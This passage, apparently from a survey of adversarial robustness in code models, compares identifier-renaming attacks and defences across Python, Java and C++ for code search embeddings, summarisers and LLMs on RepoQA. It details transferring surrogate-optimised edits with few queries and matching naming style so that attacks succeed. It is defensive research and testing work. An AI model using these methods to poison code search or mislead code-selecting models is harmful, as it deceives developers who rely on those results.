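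The effect on search results differed even more. For each query, the researchers changed 10% of the irrelevant programs and counted how often the correct program still came first. For the closed model Voyage-code-3, the rate fell from 79.40% to 4.40% on CosQA, but only from 80.99% to 48.48% on CLARC. They did not repeat the ranking test on HumanEval-X, so it is unclear whether this gap would also shrink.

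Their main explanation is that an irrelevant program needs a larger gain in similarity to outrank a correct one on CLARC. With OASIS, a correct program's average similarity to the query exceeds an irrelevant program's by 31 points on CLARC and 21 on CosQA. Nomic-embed-code shows a similar pattern. But the explanation doesn't account for every model's results, since the two margins are almost equal with Voyage-code-3 and the CosQA margin is larger with CodeT5+.

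### How well edits carry over between models

The HumanEval-X experiment reran the attack in each language. The renamed programs then transferred from CodeT5+ to other models, but each program stayed in its original language. The results therefore show that the method works in several languages and that its edits work on several models, but not that a name found in Python would work in Java.

Reusing edits optimised on one model to attack another can take far fewer queries than attacking the second model directly. In a test on 1,000 CosQA pairs, edits optimised on CodeT5+ raised similarity on Voyage-code-3 by an average of 28.03 points, with one query to Voyage-code-3 per pair. A direct attack on Voyage-code-3, using a search adapted from *CodeAttack*, made about 10.8 million queries and raised similarity by only 5.18 points.

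A tester can also use the surrogate to predict which edits will work best on larger models. On HumanEval-X, the rank correlation between the gain on CodeT5+ and the gain on the larger models was about 0.56 in Python, 0.49 in C++ and 0.47 in Java. A correlation of 1 would mean that the edits ranked in the same order on every model. The researchers suggest that models learn more consistent representations of Python because their training data contains so much of it, but they did not test this.

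ACCENT's edits also carry over between models in both languages, keeping most of their effect, although somewhat less in Python. In Java, renaming identifiers to attack the Transformer reduced the LSTM's BLEU score by 55%, compared with 63% when the renaming targeted the LSTM itself. In Python, the reductions were 32% and 41%.

### Large language models in several languages

*Vulnerable Code Search* also tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro on RepoQA, a benchmark in which a model reads a description and picks the matching function from a set of candidates. The researchers replaced two of the wrong candidates with versions they had renamed using CodeT5+. They also ran the attack without the restriction on naming style.

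| Model | Language | Original accuracy | Full attack | Attack without style restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Python | 96% | 81% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | C++ | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Java | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Python | 95% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | C++ | 92% | 72% | 90% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Java | 95% | 77% | 89% |

On RepoQA, the full attack lowers accuracy by 20 to 22 points in C++, 18 to 21 in Java, 15 or 16 in Python, and 14 to 16 in Rust and TypeScript. C++ is the easiest of the five to attack here, although Python looked far easier than C++ in the comparison between CosQA and CLARC. RepoQA takes its functions from real repositories, so the problems differ between languages. The paper lists only 200 RepoQA queries in total, so a few queries could account for much of the difference.

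Naming style affects these large language models far more than the embedding models. Without the style restriction, GPT-5.4-mini loses only 3 points in Python and 6 in Java under the attack. On CodeT5+, removing the restriction slightly increases the attack's effect. A renaming attack ported to Java or Python should therefore follow that language's naming conventions if it targets a large language model. Otherwise, the attack may fail because its names look odd, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

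### How well defences work in each language

Adversarial training, a common defence, adds attacked programs to the training data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their models on original and attacked methods, then attacked the new models. The table shows the CodeSearchNet results. The last two columns give the share of F1 score each model loses under attack, before and after adversarial training.

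| Model | Language | F1 under attack | Points recovered | Share lost before | Share lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Java | 17.2 to 32.8 | 15.6 | 47% | 13% |
| seq2seq | Python | 16.2 to 32.2 | 16.0 | 44% | 11% |
| code2seq | Java | 19.6 to 27.5 | 7.9 | 50% | 32% |
| code2seq | Python | 21.0 to 23.8 | 2.8 | 44% | 36% |

The defence works about equally well in both languages for seq2seq, but for code2seq it recovers nearly three times as many points in Java as in Python. The Java code2seq model was also more vulnerable to begin with, and after training the two models lose similar shares of their scores. On Py150, the other Python dataset, code2seq recovers 5.8 points, so the recovery of only 2.8 points on CodeSearchNet's Python data may be partly due to that dataset.

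Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq gains less from the defence because one edit can change many tree paths at once. That could explain the difference between the two models, but not why code2seq recovers less in Python than in Java.

The defence in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* replaces some identifiers with a placeholder during training, so that the model relies on them less. With this defence, the Transformer's score under attack rises from 13.23 to 40.10 in Java and from 18.87 to 28.65 in Python. The defended models are similarly vulnerable in the two languages, losing 11% of their scores under attack in Java and 13% in Python, although the recovery again looks much larger in Java.

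A defence can also damage a model much more in one language than in another. The same researchers tried ordinary data augmentation, which retrains the model on a mixture of original and attacked programs. This lowered Rencos's score on unmodified code only slightly in Java, from 44.00 to 41.47, but by more than half in Python, from 33.34 to 15.58. A tester who ports a defence should therefore recheck the model's performance on unmodified code in each language.

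### Reusing an edit or a defence in another language

The attacks above all search for new edits in each program. *CodeAttack* describes its attack as transferable across languages, meaning that the same method runs on each of them. None of these experiments takes a name that fooled a model on a Python program and puts it in the Java version of that program.

In code search, such names may carry over to other languages because the useful ones often resemble words in the query, which is in English whatever the programming language. On CosQA, *Vulnerable Code Search* raised similarity on CodeT5+ by 30.91 points using the query words instead of gradients, compared with 38.86 for the full method. A name such as `load_fast` could therefore help in Java too, perhaps written as `loadFast`. There is less reason to expect a name to carry over when a classifier has linked it to one answer because of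 a quirk in its training data, as with `sushu`.

HumanEval-X would allow a direct test. The tester could find a successful renaming in a Python solution, identify the variable that plays the same role in the Java solution, and compare three new names for it:

1. the name found in Python, adjusted to Java style
2. a name found by running the attack on the Java program
3. a random name in Java style.

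The share of the effect that carries over is

(effect of Python name − effect of random name) / (effect of Java name − effect of random name)

Suppose the Python name raises similarity by 18 points, the Java name by 24 and the random name by 2. The share is then (18 − 2) / (24 − 2), or about 73%. The random name serves as a baseline because any change of name might have some effect. The same design would work for inserted strings, as long as they appear at the same point in all three programs.

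Testing a defence across languages requires training one model that processes both languages on attacked Java programs, then running a new attack on it in Python. The experiments above do not include this test. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained each model on a single language, and Srikant and colleagues report adversarial training only for Python.

A defence must be tested with edits optimised on the defended model, because old edits can make it look better than it is. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, the researchers retrained CodeT5+ on attacked CosQA programs along with normal search data. Edits optimised on the original model then raised similarity by only 4.00 points, down from 39.90, but edits optimised on the retrained model raised it by 34.70 points. A model trained only on attacked programs resisted the new attack better, with an increase of 7.14 points, but its search quality fell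 by more than half. These results come from Python, so they do not show whether either kind of training would protect the model in Java or C++.

### The missing C programs

None of the datasets used to compare languages here includes C as a separate language. HumanEval-X and RepoQA include C++, while CodeSearchNet has neither C nor C++. C++ is only a partial substitute for C, because a C++ solution that uses `vector` or `string` will not compile as C and gives the model different names and library calls to read.

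The closest comparison that includes C comes from the RNNS results on problem classification, but each language had its own set of problems. A contest archive that accepts all three languages could allow a closer comparison. The tester would choose problems with enough correct submissions in C, Java and Python, then train a classifier for each language on the same problems and the same number of programs.
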